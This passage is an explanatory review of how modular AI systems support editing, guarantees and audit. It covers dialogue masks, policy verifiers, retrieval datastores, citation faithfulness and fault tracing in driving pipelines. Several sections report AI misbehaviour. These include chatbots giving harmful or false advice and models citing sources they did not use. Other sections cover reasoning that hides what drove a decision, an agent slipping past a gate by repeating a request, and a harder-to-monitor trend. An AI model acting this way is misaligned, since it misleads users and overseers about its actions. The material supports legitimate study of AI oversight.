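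All this weakens the editing case for a modular pipeline, but engineers can still use the boundary between modules to check what else an edit changed. Suppose they retrain only the perception component of the pipeline y = h(g(f(x))), from f to f′, and run both versions on recorded camera images. Wherever f′(x) = f(x), the command to the car is also the same, so they need to study only the scenes in which the list of objects changed. In practice, a retrained detector moves almost every box by a few centimetres, so the engineers have to choose a tolerance. With a single network, they can still compare old and new steering commands, but they have no list of objects to help them understand a difference.

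Both comparisons cover only recorded scenes. If 30,000 independent recordings show no difference, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the change affects fewer than about one scene in 10,000. They could get much stronger evidence about the rolling-stop function by reading the code.

*Hidden Technical Debt* recommends keeping a frozen, versioned copy of a component's output until developers have tested the update, and measuring results separately for different slices of the data. A frozen copy is possible only if there is an interface to freeze. In jointly trained systems such as UniAD, the modules pass each other learned vectors, so engineers probably have to retrain the later modules whenever they replace an earlier one.

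### Action masks in a dialogue manager

The clearest example of a guarantee inside a partly learned system comes from chatbots. *Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) describes a chatbot that learns from example conversations but can still be made to obey a few fixed rules, such as a bank's requirement that customers log in before they see account information. Its dialogue manager combines a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one turn to the next, with ordinary code that developers write.

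At each turn the system works through the following steps.

1. It converts the user's message into numbers and picks out names and other entities.
2. The developers' code looks the entities up, for example by matching "Jennifer Jones" to a row in a database, and returns an action mask. The mask m has a 1 for every action that is allowed now and a 0 for every action that is not.
3. The network gives each possible action a a probability p(a). An action is either a call to an outside program or a sentence template such as "<city>, right?".
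4. The system multiplies the probabilities by the mask and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

p′(a) = m(a)·p(a) / Σ_b m(b)·p(b)

5. It takes the most probable action, and more code fills in the names.

Suppose the user wants to phone Jennifer Jones and the code has not yet found her number. The network gives "place the call" a probability of 0.7, "ask which Jennifer Jones" 0.2 and "say goodbye" 0.1. The mask sets the call's probability to zero, however high it was, so the chatbot cannot place the call. Rescaling raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33, and the chatbot asks which Jennifer Jones the user means.

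The formula also limits side effects. For any two actions that remain allowed, p′(a)/p′(b) = p(a)/p(b), so the mask does not change their relative probabilities, and in turns where it forbids nothing, it changes nothing. A developer who adds a rule to a trained system therefore knows that the system will follow it and has a good idea of what else changed. The rule can still affect later turns, because the network receives its own last action as an input.

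Williams and colleagues tested the masks on restaurant conversations, using simple rules such as offering a restaurant only after database results have arrived. All the hand-written code came to about 250 lines. On simulated conversations, every version reached 100% accuracy, and the mask reduced the number of training examples needed. On conversations with real people, the chatbot chose exactly the reference reply in 54.0% of turns without the mask and 53.1% with it, or 55.6% and 52.7% for a version with a richer representation of the user's words. So the masks did not make the chatbot better at conversation. They are useful for ruling out particular actions, which an average over all turns hardly measures.

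The same researchers built a customer-support version for Microsoft with no mask, because any question could sensibly follow any other. After about 30 training conversations, the network did better than the rule-based manager that Microsoft's support professionals had written. Hand-written rules were useful for forbidding actions but worse than the network at choosing among permitted ones.

A mask is also only as reliable as the information it uses. A bank's computer has a reliable record of whether a customer has logged in, but to determine whether the customer has agreed to a payment, a component has to interpret their answer. If it mistakes "I suppose not" for consent, the mask will allow the payment.

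### Two chatbots that gave the wrong advice

Because a Hybrid Code Network uses only templates, its owner can read every sentence it might produce, apart from the names that the code fills in. Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to the public, began with a similar safeguard. According to news reports at the time, its developers had built a rule-based system that chose among prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added a feature that generated answers with AI. In May 2023 users reported that Tessa had recommended cutting calories and weighing oneself regularly, which is dangerous advice for people with eating disorders, and the association took it offline. Cass said that its contract covered the added feature, while the association said that nobody had told it about the change.

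The dieting advice probably came from the generative feature, so Tessa's failure would be that of a hybrid system rather than a single network. The association could have confirmed that the prewritten replies contained no dieting tips. After the upgrade, that check no longer covered everything the chatbot might write, even if every old rule was still in place. A component can guarantee something about a system's output only while all of that output passes through it.

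The other well-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, although the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

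The Air Canada case is good evidence that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers, but it is not evidence for or against either architecture. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had given it no information about the nature of the chatbot. People often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy, but the conversation took place in the month when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an older system with scripted answers is at least as plausible. Somebody may have typed the wrong rule or forgotten to update it.

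### A program or a model in charge of the conversation

Hybrid Code Networks predate today's language models, which leaves open whether a programmed dialogue manager is still worth having. *clem:todd* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) compares three ways to build a booking chatbot from the same language model. In the first, the model gets a single prompt and requests database searches and bookings itself. The second uses separate model calls to detect what the user wants, extract the slots and write the reply, and a program runs these steps in a fixed order. The third has the same components as the second, but a language model decides which to use next.

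The researchers used 117 tasks that ended in a restaurant, hotel or train booking, with another language model playing the customer. The table gives the share of tasks in which each chatbot made the right booking.

| Language model | Single model | Programmed manager | Model-run manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
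| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The programmed manager did clearly worse with the three larger models. With GPT-4o, it completed about 19 fewer tasks than the single model, while the model-run manager completed only three or four more than the single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Kranti and colleagues found that the separate components often lost track of the customer's goals because none of them had the whole conversation. They also warn that their pipeline was deliberately simple and that its design may account for some of the low scores. With GPT-4o, the programmed version took 8.6 seconds per conversation, compared with 4.1 for the single model.

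GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and several generations of models have followed. The test also measured whether the chatbots completed bookings, so it shows how many more bookings fail with a programmed manager, but not whether the manager lets an owner forbid one.

The smallest model in the table did better with either kind of manager than alone. *Modular LLM Pipeline for Task-Oriented Customer Service Dialogue*, a master's thesis presented in Athens in June 2026, later found a similar pattern. It compared a single model with a pipeline in which separate model calls tracked the conversation and wrote the reply, with an ordinary database lookup and a gate that applied the company's policy between them. Splitting the work substantially helped weaker models that struggled to do everything in one prompt, but it could hurt the strongest open-source models, which already handled the whole job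 reliably. If that holds generally, performance is becoming a weaker reason to divide up a chatbot, and the case for doing so depends more on control.

### Who keeps track of the procedure

Some rules concern the order of steps. A telecom company may require its agents to identify the customer, diagnose the fault, ask for consent, apply the fix and check that it worked. A language model can skip a step in a long conversation even when its instructions list them all. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested whether it helps to have something outside the model track the procedure, which is close to what a classical dialogue manager did.

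Before any conversation, a language model converts the company's written policy into a graph. Each node is a step with a condition for completing it, and each arrow leads to a possible next step. The researchers checked the graphs against the policies by hand. During a conversation, a separate model, the verifier, runs after each customer message. It starts from the recorded position in the graph, moves past every step the conversation has completed, and stops at the first incomplete one. A customer's own choices count as soon as they are stated, but facts such as eligibility count only if a database or tool has confirmed them. Ordinary code stores the new position, and the agent receives a message about what to do next.

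If the agent tries to change an account before completing the required steps, a gate removes that request and the system runs the verifier again.

Kang and colleagues used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They ran each task four times and counted it as passed only if all four runs succeeded. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run would pass all four only 41% of the time. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average score across the three domains rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The shop score went from 0.60 to 0.61, which is not a significant difference.

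To find out what caused the gain, the researchers removed parts of the system and tested each version on 40 telecom tasks. In 21 tasks the agent had to avoid a forbidden change, and in the other 19 it had to complete a permitted one properly. The table shows how many tasks each version passed, calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Forbidden change (21) | Permitted change (19) | All 40 |
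|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 9 | 1 | 10 (0.250) |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 12 | 1 | 13 (0.325) |
| Outside verifier with the policy text but no graph | 13 | 1 | 14 (0.350) |
| Outside verifier with the graph | 14 | 13 | 27 (0.675) |

The agent with the graph in its prompt had the same procedure and ran on the same model as the full system, but it had to infer from the conversation which steps were complete. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of keeping the state (the record of completed steps) outside the agent, though imperfectly, because this version also lost the reminders and the gate. But the version with an outside verifier and no graph kept both of those, along with the extra model calls, and scored only 0.350. The improvement required both a definite list of steps and something outside the agent to track progress through it.

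Results also differed between the two kinds of task. On forbidden changes, the full system passed 14 tasks and the agent alone passed 9, but the versions with only the graph or only the verifier passed just one or two fewer than the full system. On permitted changes, the full system passed 13 tasks and every other version passed 1. Forbidding a single action may not require a tracker. On the 24 airline tasks with a forbidden change, a simpler system that only checked proposed account changes passed all 24, while PolicyGuide passed 22. In these results, an outside dialogue manager helps mainly by enforcing a sequence of steps.

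The gate can let unauthorized requests through. After removing one, it switches off until the customer's next message so that the agent doesn't get stuck. An agent that ignores the reminder and immediately repeats the request will succeed. The verifier is a language model that can misjudge whether a step is complete, and if it fails to run, the conversation continues without it. Simulated customers who lied about their eligibility obtained a forbidden change in about 7 of 80 attempts with the gate, compared with 16 of 80 against the agent alone.

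Kang and colleagues also prove what a guarantee would take. Call a conversation so far, τ, valid if it can still continue in a way that complies with the policy. A first deviation is a valid τ together with a next action e by the agent that makes it invalid. Let D be the set of all first deviations that could happen, and C the set of those that the verifier examines before the action takes effect. Then a verifier that never errs and can always block will keep every conversation valid if and only if

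C = D

The agent can make any deviation outside C without being checked. For example, a gate on account changes misses an agent that tells a customer to reset a phone before diagnosing the fault, because that instruction doesn't change the account. PolicyGuide's verifier runs once per customer message, so it can miss a deviation if the agent takes several actions in a row.

The owner can also reuse an outside graph with another model. The airline graph that GPT 5.4 wrote also raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 0.72 to 0.78) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.48 to 0.68). People then have to check the graph carefully. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *ChatSOP*, go further and have a model predict the procedure from a short description of the task, such as activating a credit card. This saves work, but if the model leaves out the identity check, the system will follow a procedure without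 one.

### Redirecting a single model in plain words

A single language model is often the easiest system to edit, because its owner can write an instruction. Suppose a restaurant wants its chatbot to offer customers who mention a wheelchair a table on the ground floor. In a classical pipeline, developers would add a slot, label examples so that the language-understanding component learns to fill it, and write a new rule for the dialogue manager. With a single model, they add one sentence to the prompt and make sure that the database lists each table's floor. The single-model chatbot in *clem:todd* was directed only by its prompt, and with GPT-4o it completed 81% of its bookings. Pipelines have a corresponding weakness, which Williams and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Designers have to decide in advance what the conversation's state should contain, and the component that picks the next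 step depends only on that state.

An instruction does not guarantee compliance, however, and it can change behaviour that the owner meant to leave alone. In the PolicyGuide experiments, GPT 5.4 passed 23 of 40 shop tasks when it had only the written policy, and 14 when the researchers added the graph of the same policy to its prompt. The graph was correct and introduced no new rules, but the agent became much less reliable at completing permitted changes.

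Long prompts have a similar effect. *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping assistant for the Korean messaging service KakaoTalk, which has to follow many rules about tools, formats and what it may recommend. The paper compares one prompt containing every instruction with a graph in which each step has its own short prompt. With GPT-4o, the graph raised the share of replies in the required format from 77.8% to 96.4%, and the share with the right tool call from 86.4% to 88.8%. Even with the graph, about one reply in 28 broke the format, which would be too often for a safety rule.

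Park and colleagues later fine-tuned one model for all the steps, so the steps shared a set of weights even though the graph separated their instructions. This entangled the steps during training, because a conversation contains replies from several steps, each written under different instructions. Training the model on all of those replies under one step's prompt would teach it to disregard that prompt, so the researchers excluded the other steps' replies from the loss.

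Researchers are also trying to recover a dialogue manager from inside a single network. Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-IM*, worked with speech models whose weights they left unchanged. They trained a small controller to read the network's internal activations and predict which of five conversational moves should come next, such as asking a question or acknowledging an instruction. For each move m they found a direction v_m in the activations that goes with it, and while the network generated its reply they added a multiple of that direction:

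h ← h + α·c·v_m

Here h is the activation at one layer, c is its typical size and α sets the strength. With the intervention, 46.9% of replies matched the move that a human had made, compared with 34.4% without it. Fine-tuning the networks on human replies gave almost the same result, 46.6%. When a language model chose the move and the prompt described it, only 27.6% matched, perhaps mainly because the model often chose the wrong move.

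Avsian and colleagues also tested the steering on its own, by supplying the move that the human had made. The network produced that move in 60.0% of cases. A developer can therefore steer a fused network towards one kind of reply without retraining it, but this is less reliable than the mask in a Hybrid Code Network, which excludes a forbidden action every time.

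## Whether the record shows what caused the output

When a chatbot breaks a rule despite its instructions, its owner has to find out why, and whether they can depends on what the system recorded. A useful audit record passes four tests.

- It exists. The system saved the information at the time, so nobody has to guess at it later.
- A person can read it.
- It is complete, meaning that it includes everything that made a difference to the output.
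- It is faithful, meaning that the information in it actually caused the output and does not merely fit it.

Many records pass only some of these tests. A file with all of a network's internal numbers is complete and faithful, but nobody can read it. UniAD's list of detected objects is readable but incomplete, because the planner can react to something not on the list. An explanation that a chatbot writes after answering can be clear and plausible without having affected the answer.

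To define completeness and faithfulness more exactly, suppose the output is y = F(r, u), where r is the information in the record and u is everything else the system used. The record is complete if nothing outside it can affect the output, so that F(r, u) = F(r, u′) for every possible u′. It is faithful if changing r to r′ in a relevant way would have changed the output, so that F(r, u) ≠ F(r′, u). In a strict driving pipeline, the planner receives only the forecast paths, so a log of those paths is a complete record of the planner's input. Faithfulness is harder to test when information is duplicated. If a chatbot reads the same fact in two documents, changing one of them may not change the answer, even though the chatbot used both.

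### Keeping documents outside the network

In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate search component finds documents and a language model uses them to answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system.

1. Before any question arrives, software cuts Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and adds the page title to each.
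2. When a question comes in, a keyword search picks out 30 passages.
3. A small neural network ranks them, and the best five go into the language model's prompt along with the question.
4. The model predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer, and then writes a version with citations.

A language model without a search component answers from its weights, and nobody can point to the weights that contain a particular refund rule. If the model has a search component, the owner can log which passages the model received. The owner can also correct a rule by editing one page, without retraining anything, or delete a document so that the search no longer finds it.

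Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, took this separation further for legal reasons. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain text and permissively licensed code and text. They put copyrighted material in a datastore that the model uses only when it runs, and tried two ways of using the datastore.

In the nearest-neighbour method, the system stores every token of the datastore together with a vector that represents the words before it. When the model is about to write a token, the system finds stored passages with similar preceding words and checks which token came next in each. It then combines the two sources:

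P(y | x) = λ·P_weights(y | x) + (1 − λ)·P_datastore(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In one example, the model had to continue a sentence about a mass breakout from the wizard prison in the sixth Harry Potter novel. The closest stored passage came from the fourth novel and ended with "Azkaban". If λ is 0.5, and the weights give this word a probability of 0.02 while the datastore gives it 0.90, the total is 0.46, of which 0.45 comes from the datastore. An auditor can therefore see how much the stored text contributed to each word.

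The other method puts the most similar passage into the model's prompt, which is how most retrieval systems work today. Min and colleagues say both methods have built-in attribution, but with this one the log shows only what the model received, not how much it relied on the passage. The nearest-neighbour method is easier to audit and also performed better. Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike the training data, average perplexity was 19.0 with no datastore, 16.9 with passages in the prompt and 12.0 with nearest neighbours. A comparable model trained mostly on restricted text scored 11.3. Both retrieval methods made the system considerably slower.

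To test deletion, the researchers measured how well the system predicted each Harry Potter book when the datastore held the other six. The average perplexity was 12.9. It rose to 16.5 when they removed all the Harry Potter books, and was 17.4 with no datastore. Deletion removed 80% of the datastore's benefit, and the other books in it presumably account for the rest.

Min and colleagues can guarantee that a deleted text no longer contributes to SILO's output through the datastore. This guarantee is strong because SILO's weights were never trained on the restricted collection. An ordinary chatbot was probably trained on many of the public documents that its search component finds, so it may still repeat a document's contents after the owner deletes the document.

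### Removing part of the weights

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, made some of the trained weights removable too. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a language model in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that picks which of them process each token. Developers usually train the experts and the router together, which entangles them. In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts from a shared public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private data. The layer's output is

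y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ)·Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ is expert i, r(x)ᵢ is the router's score for it, and the sum covers only the experts with the highest scores. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router. To remove an owner's data, an operator deletes the expert and its row.

When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news and scored about the same on unrelated tasks. It kept some of the skill. The public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the model with all its experts.

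In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo's removable design averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, while a conventional mixture of experts trained on all the same data averaged 51.5. The gap was largest in programming, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the conventional model scored 27.0. However, the conventional model took about twice as much computation, and a version trained with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo and half the data averaged 46.3. A developer with limited computing power may therefore lose no performance by choosing the removable design.

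The average of 47.8 was also measured after a final step in which the researchers tuned the whole router on public texts chosen because they resembled the private ones. This tuning could leave a faint trace of an owner's data in the other experts' rows. Without it, the average was 46.7.

FlexOlmo is more useful for deletion than for auditing. The router's scores show which experts handled a token but not which document the information came from, and the public expert is often active as well. The model can also leak private text. When Shi and colleagues gave it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced what followed for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the mathematics data. Still, Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that a Danish project based its own architecture on FlexOlmo so that institutions could contribute without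 pooling sensitive data.

### Citations added to an answer the model already had

A retrieval log lists the documents the model could have used. Citations appear to show which ones it did use, but the model generates the citations too. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the claim and causally affected it. Suppose a chatbot answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that states this fact. The citation is correct, but it is not faithful if the chatbot took the answer from its weights and then looked for a page to support it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

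They tested for it with Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to cite sources in its answers. The questions came from a collection of 1,444 real user queries. For each question, they took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Carl Weathers" in answer to who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. They added the phrase to the end of another document and ran the question again. In one case, the model then cited Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now ended with the actor's name.

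| Document that received the phrase | New answers that kept the phrase | Answers that cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's headline figure is that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The experiment measured only how often the model cited an altered document, and the 57% comes from one of the conditions most likely to produce a mistake. An altered document, such as a film page that ends with "Carl Weathers", looks a bit like evidence. When Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document, it produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% when it had the documents it originally cited, so a few of the altered documents may have been enough to answer from.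 The results show that Command R+ often cited a document because it contained the right words, but not how often its everyday citations were unfaithful.

### Altering the document to find the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, got closer to an everyday rate by changing the facts in the documents. Suppose a user asks when the Seljuk Empire began, two retrieved passages give the year 1037, and the chatbot answers "1037" and cites both. Deleting one passage wouldn't show whether the chatbot used it, because the other still contains the date. Even if an auditor deleted both, a chatbot that had read the date in a passage may also be able to recall it. Across six models, 10% to 60% of the values a model took from the passages were ones it could also produce without them.

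Abbas and colleagues instead replaced the date in every passage with a false one, 1866, and asked again. If the passages had caused the original answer, it would have changed to 1866. The model still answered 1037, so the answer came from its weights, yet it cited the passages, which now contradicted it. In another case they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model answered that Apple released it on 29 June 1967, which is absurd but faithful to the cited text.

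They asked each model 800 questions. In the smallest version of Qwen2.5, which has 0.5 billion weights, 1.2% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The rate was 13.3% in the largest version they tested, which has 14 billion weights, and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with 3 billion weights or more, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

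These rates depend on the size of the change. The table shows the share of claims from memory for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Distance of the false date from the true one | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a wildly implausible date is behaving sensibly, and it might still have used the passage if the date had been right. The smallest change to the date is therefore the fairest test of whether the model uses the passage. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false date but added that it looked wrong. This is the best response for an auditor because it reveals both sources, the passage and the model's own knowledge.

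The test is also easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the passages but not in the passage titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a title. When they fixed this, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Developers often check citations by having another model judge whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that this did no better than chance at picking out claims made from memory. They say it fails because a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. This explanation is right for ordinary use, where the memory and the passage usually agree and even a perfect judge could not tell which one the claim came from. It does not fully explain the experiment, in which the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory and the judge also failed to notice a wrong date.

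The best of the ten detection methods compared measured how the model's probabilities for the disputed date changed when it was given the passages. This worked better than chance but not well enough to use. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The method detects whether the model could have recalled the date, but models often follow the passage even when they could. The Qwen model with 7 billion weights could recall the date in 220 cases and still used the altered passage in 191 of them.

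### Looking inside the network

Two other studies from 2026 looked for the source in the network's internal activity. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same simple question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to start a citation. An important early step was recognizing that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering.

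When the parts of the network involved in citing were amplified by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed. Since citations can increase with so little effect on the answers, a citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. These experiments covered one small model and mostly single-fact questions, so larger models may work differently.

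In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a retrieved document was also in the training data, so a model would produce the same text whether it was reading or remembering. They compared the internal states of nine models with and without the document. A simple classifier could often tell from the difference whether the model had seen the document in training. Its AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

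A model may have seen a document in training without answering from memory. Yu and colleagues say their method cannot certify the source of an individual answer. The training documents dated from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell older text from newer. The signal disappeared on another benchmark.

### How often models ignore what they retrieve

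Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. They split questions into sub-questions and asked each one with an instruction to use only the retrieved text, with permission to use memory too, and with no text. They counted the evidence as overridden if relevant text was available but the model succeeded only when it could use its memory. This happened in 28.4% of medical sub-questions and 42.3% of general-knowledge ones. The search found nothing relevant for only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively.

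The same pattern would appear if a model refused too readily when told to use only the text, so the figures probably overstate how often models rely on memory instead of the document. The three models tested are also old, and altered or artificial documents are not typical of what a search component finds. Hagström, Marjanovic and colleagues note in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that most studies of how models use retrieved text have relied on synthetic text, while real retrieved text varies in complexity.

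For important facts, such as a refund limit, an older design gives a better record. In the Cambridge restaurant chatbot, the network wrote a placeholder and ordinary code filled in the fact from the database, so the fact could not have come from the network's memory. A retrieval chatbot could do the same by having code copy the relevant sentence from the policy page. The code might still copy the wrong sentence, but the log would show which sentence it copied.

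### Voice assistants with and without a transcript

A cascaded voice assistant has a speech recognizer that turns the caller's speech into text, a language model that writes a reply, and a synthesizer that reads the reply aloud. The language model receives only this text from the caller, so the transcript is a complete record of that input. If a caller asks to transfer fifteen pounds and the assistant transfers fifty, the logged transcript shows whether the recognizer or the language model got the amount wrong.

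A fused speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly. It can reply faster than a modular pipeline, and it can respond to tone, hesitation or sarcasm, which a plain transcript leaves out. But it may not produce a transcript, so an operator who wants one may have to run another program on the same audio. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Realtime interface, a separate model transcribes the caller's speech, and developers should treat the result as guidance, not as an exact record of what the speech model heard.

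A separate transcript can help catch errors. Suppose the fused model and the transcriber each mishear the amount in 2% of calls, independently. Then in 98% of the calls where the fused model misheard, the transcript has the right amount, and comparing it with the transfer reveals the error. In a cascade, the wrong transcript and the wrong transfer would agree, so someone would have to listen to the recording to find the mistake. But an auditor who reads "fifteen" in the separate transcript and sees a transfer of fifty cannot tell whether the fused model misheard the caller or heard correctly and then made a mistake.

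Some fused models produce part of a transcript themselves. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, predicts the text of its own speech just before the matching audio. That text influences the speech that follows, but it covers only Moshi's side of the conversation.

Transcripts also miss problems in the sound itself. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o describes rare cases during testing in which the model imitated the user's voice. To catch this, OpenAI added a classifier that checks the output audio and blocks it if the voice is not the one selected. A cascaded assistant has much less need for such a check, because its synthesizer normally uses a fixed voice and never receives the user's audio.

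### Written reasoning as a record

A single network can also produce a record by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Unlike a citation that follows the answer, this reasoning can influence the answer, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. But the answer also depends directly on the question and the weights, so the written reasoning may leave out something important or have little effect.

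*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning to justify it. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that the models could still reach the correct answer.

Those experiments planted cues or edited the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem using ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, each with one question whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no. For instance, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern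 Hemisphere and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example they give, it argued this time that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a model's answers to a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it did much worse on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of pairs with unfaithful answers was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models are no longer current. The researchers could not rule out that changing the wording led a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning might have been faithful each time.

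This test catches only contradictions between paired answers, so a low score does not show that the reasoning is complete. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed prompts to see what affected a model's choices, and found cases where the written reasoning left out important parts of the decision. The reasoning in these cases was not necessarily false, but a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it. Tools for inspecting the network's internals were no more help than reading the transcript alone. A bad plan in the written reasoning is therefore a reason to intervene, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the decision was good. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves no such text to check.

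Some driving models also write explanations. Waymo's EMMA can write its rationale too late to affect the plan, but NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model released in late 2025, generates its reasoning before the car's path. NVIDIA also rewarded the model during training when its reasoning and path agreed. That agreement makes the explanation more useful to a passenger or investigator, but it doesn't alone show that the explanation caused the path. If Alpamayo writes that it is slowing for a cyclist and then slows, the text may have caused the braking, or the camera images may have caused both. Engineers can test this by changing the text or the scene and checking whether the plan changes.

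If the car's path depended entirely on its explanation, investigators would have a complete record, but the problem of lost information would return. A car that mistakenly wrote "the road is clear" would drive on even if its cameras had detected a cyclist. A designer may reasonably prefer a car that brakes for the cyclist even when its explanation is wrong. NVIDIA's design for production cars runs a separate conventional driving system alongside the learned model, so it does not rely on the explanation for safety.

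## Finding the part that failed

Even with a complete and faithful record, engineers still have to work out which component to repair. They usually take a failed run, replace one component's output with a correct one, rerun everything after it, and check whether the failure disappears.

Suppose a car running the driving pipeline y = h(g(f(x))) hit a pedestrian. Let z₁* be the list of objects that perception should have produced, and z₂* the forecast that prediction should have produced. By this test, perception caused the crash if the command h(g(f(x))) leads to a collision but h(g(z₁*)) does not. A correct forecast also removes any error that prediction inherited from perception, so a rerun with h(z₂*) cannot show on its own that prediction was at fault. If the crash still happens with h(g(z₁*)) but not with h(z₂*), prediction made the error itself.

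The method requires someone to write down a module's correct output. That is easy when the output is a list of objects. It is much harder for jointly trained modules such as UniAD's, which pass learned vectors to each other, because nobody knows what the correct value of a learned vector would be.

### Errors that cancel out

A planner that has adapted to a detector's error can also make this test misleading. Suppose a parked car is 50 metres ahead, but the detector reports it at 45 metres. The planner plans to stop at the reported distance, so the vehicle normally halts with 5 metres to spare. One wet day, the vehicle slides 7 metres further than planned and hits the parked car.

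An investigator finds the wrong distance in the log, replaces it with the correct 50 metres and reruns the scene. The collision gets worse because the correction removes a 5-metre margin, moving the car's planned stopping point to the other car's bumper.

The test correctly shows that the detector's error did not cause this crash, but that error hides a second fault, which is that the planner leaves no margin of its own. Engineers would have to correct both faults to make the car safe, and they would never learn this from a test that replaces one output at a time.

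Replacement can also give odd results when more than one component fails. If the camera and the radar both missed a pedestrian, correcting either one prevents the crash, so both count as causes. If a wrong forecast and faulty brakes were each enough to cause the crash, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause. Engineers can look for such cases by correcting components in combination, but even five components have 31 combinations.

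### Repairing a captioning system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a system of three trained components that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker compared the captions with the picture and picked one.

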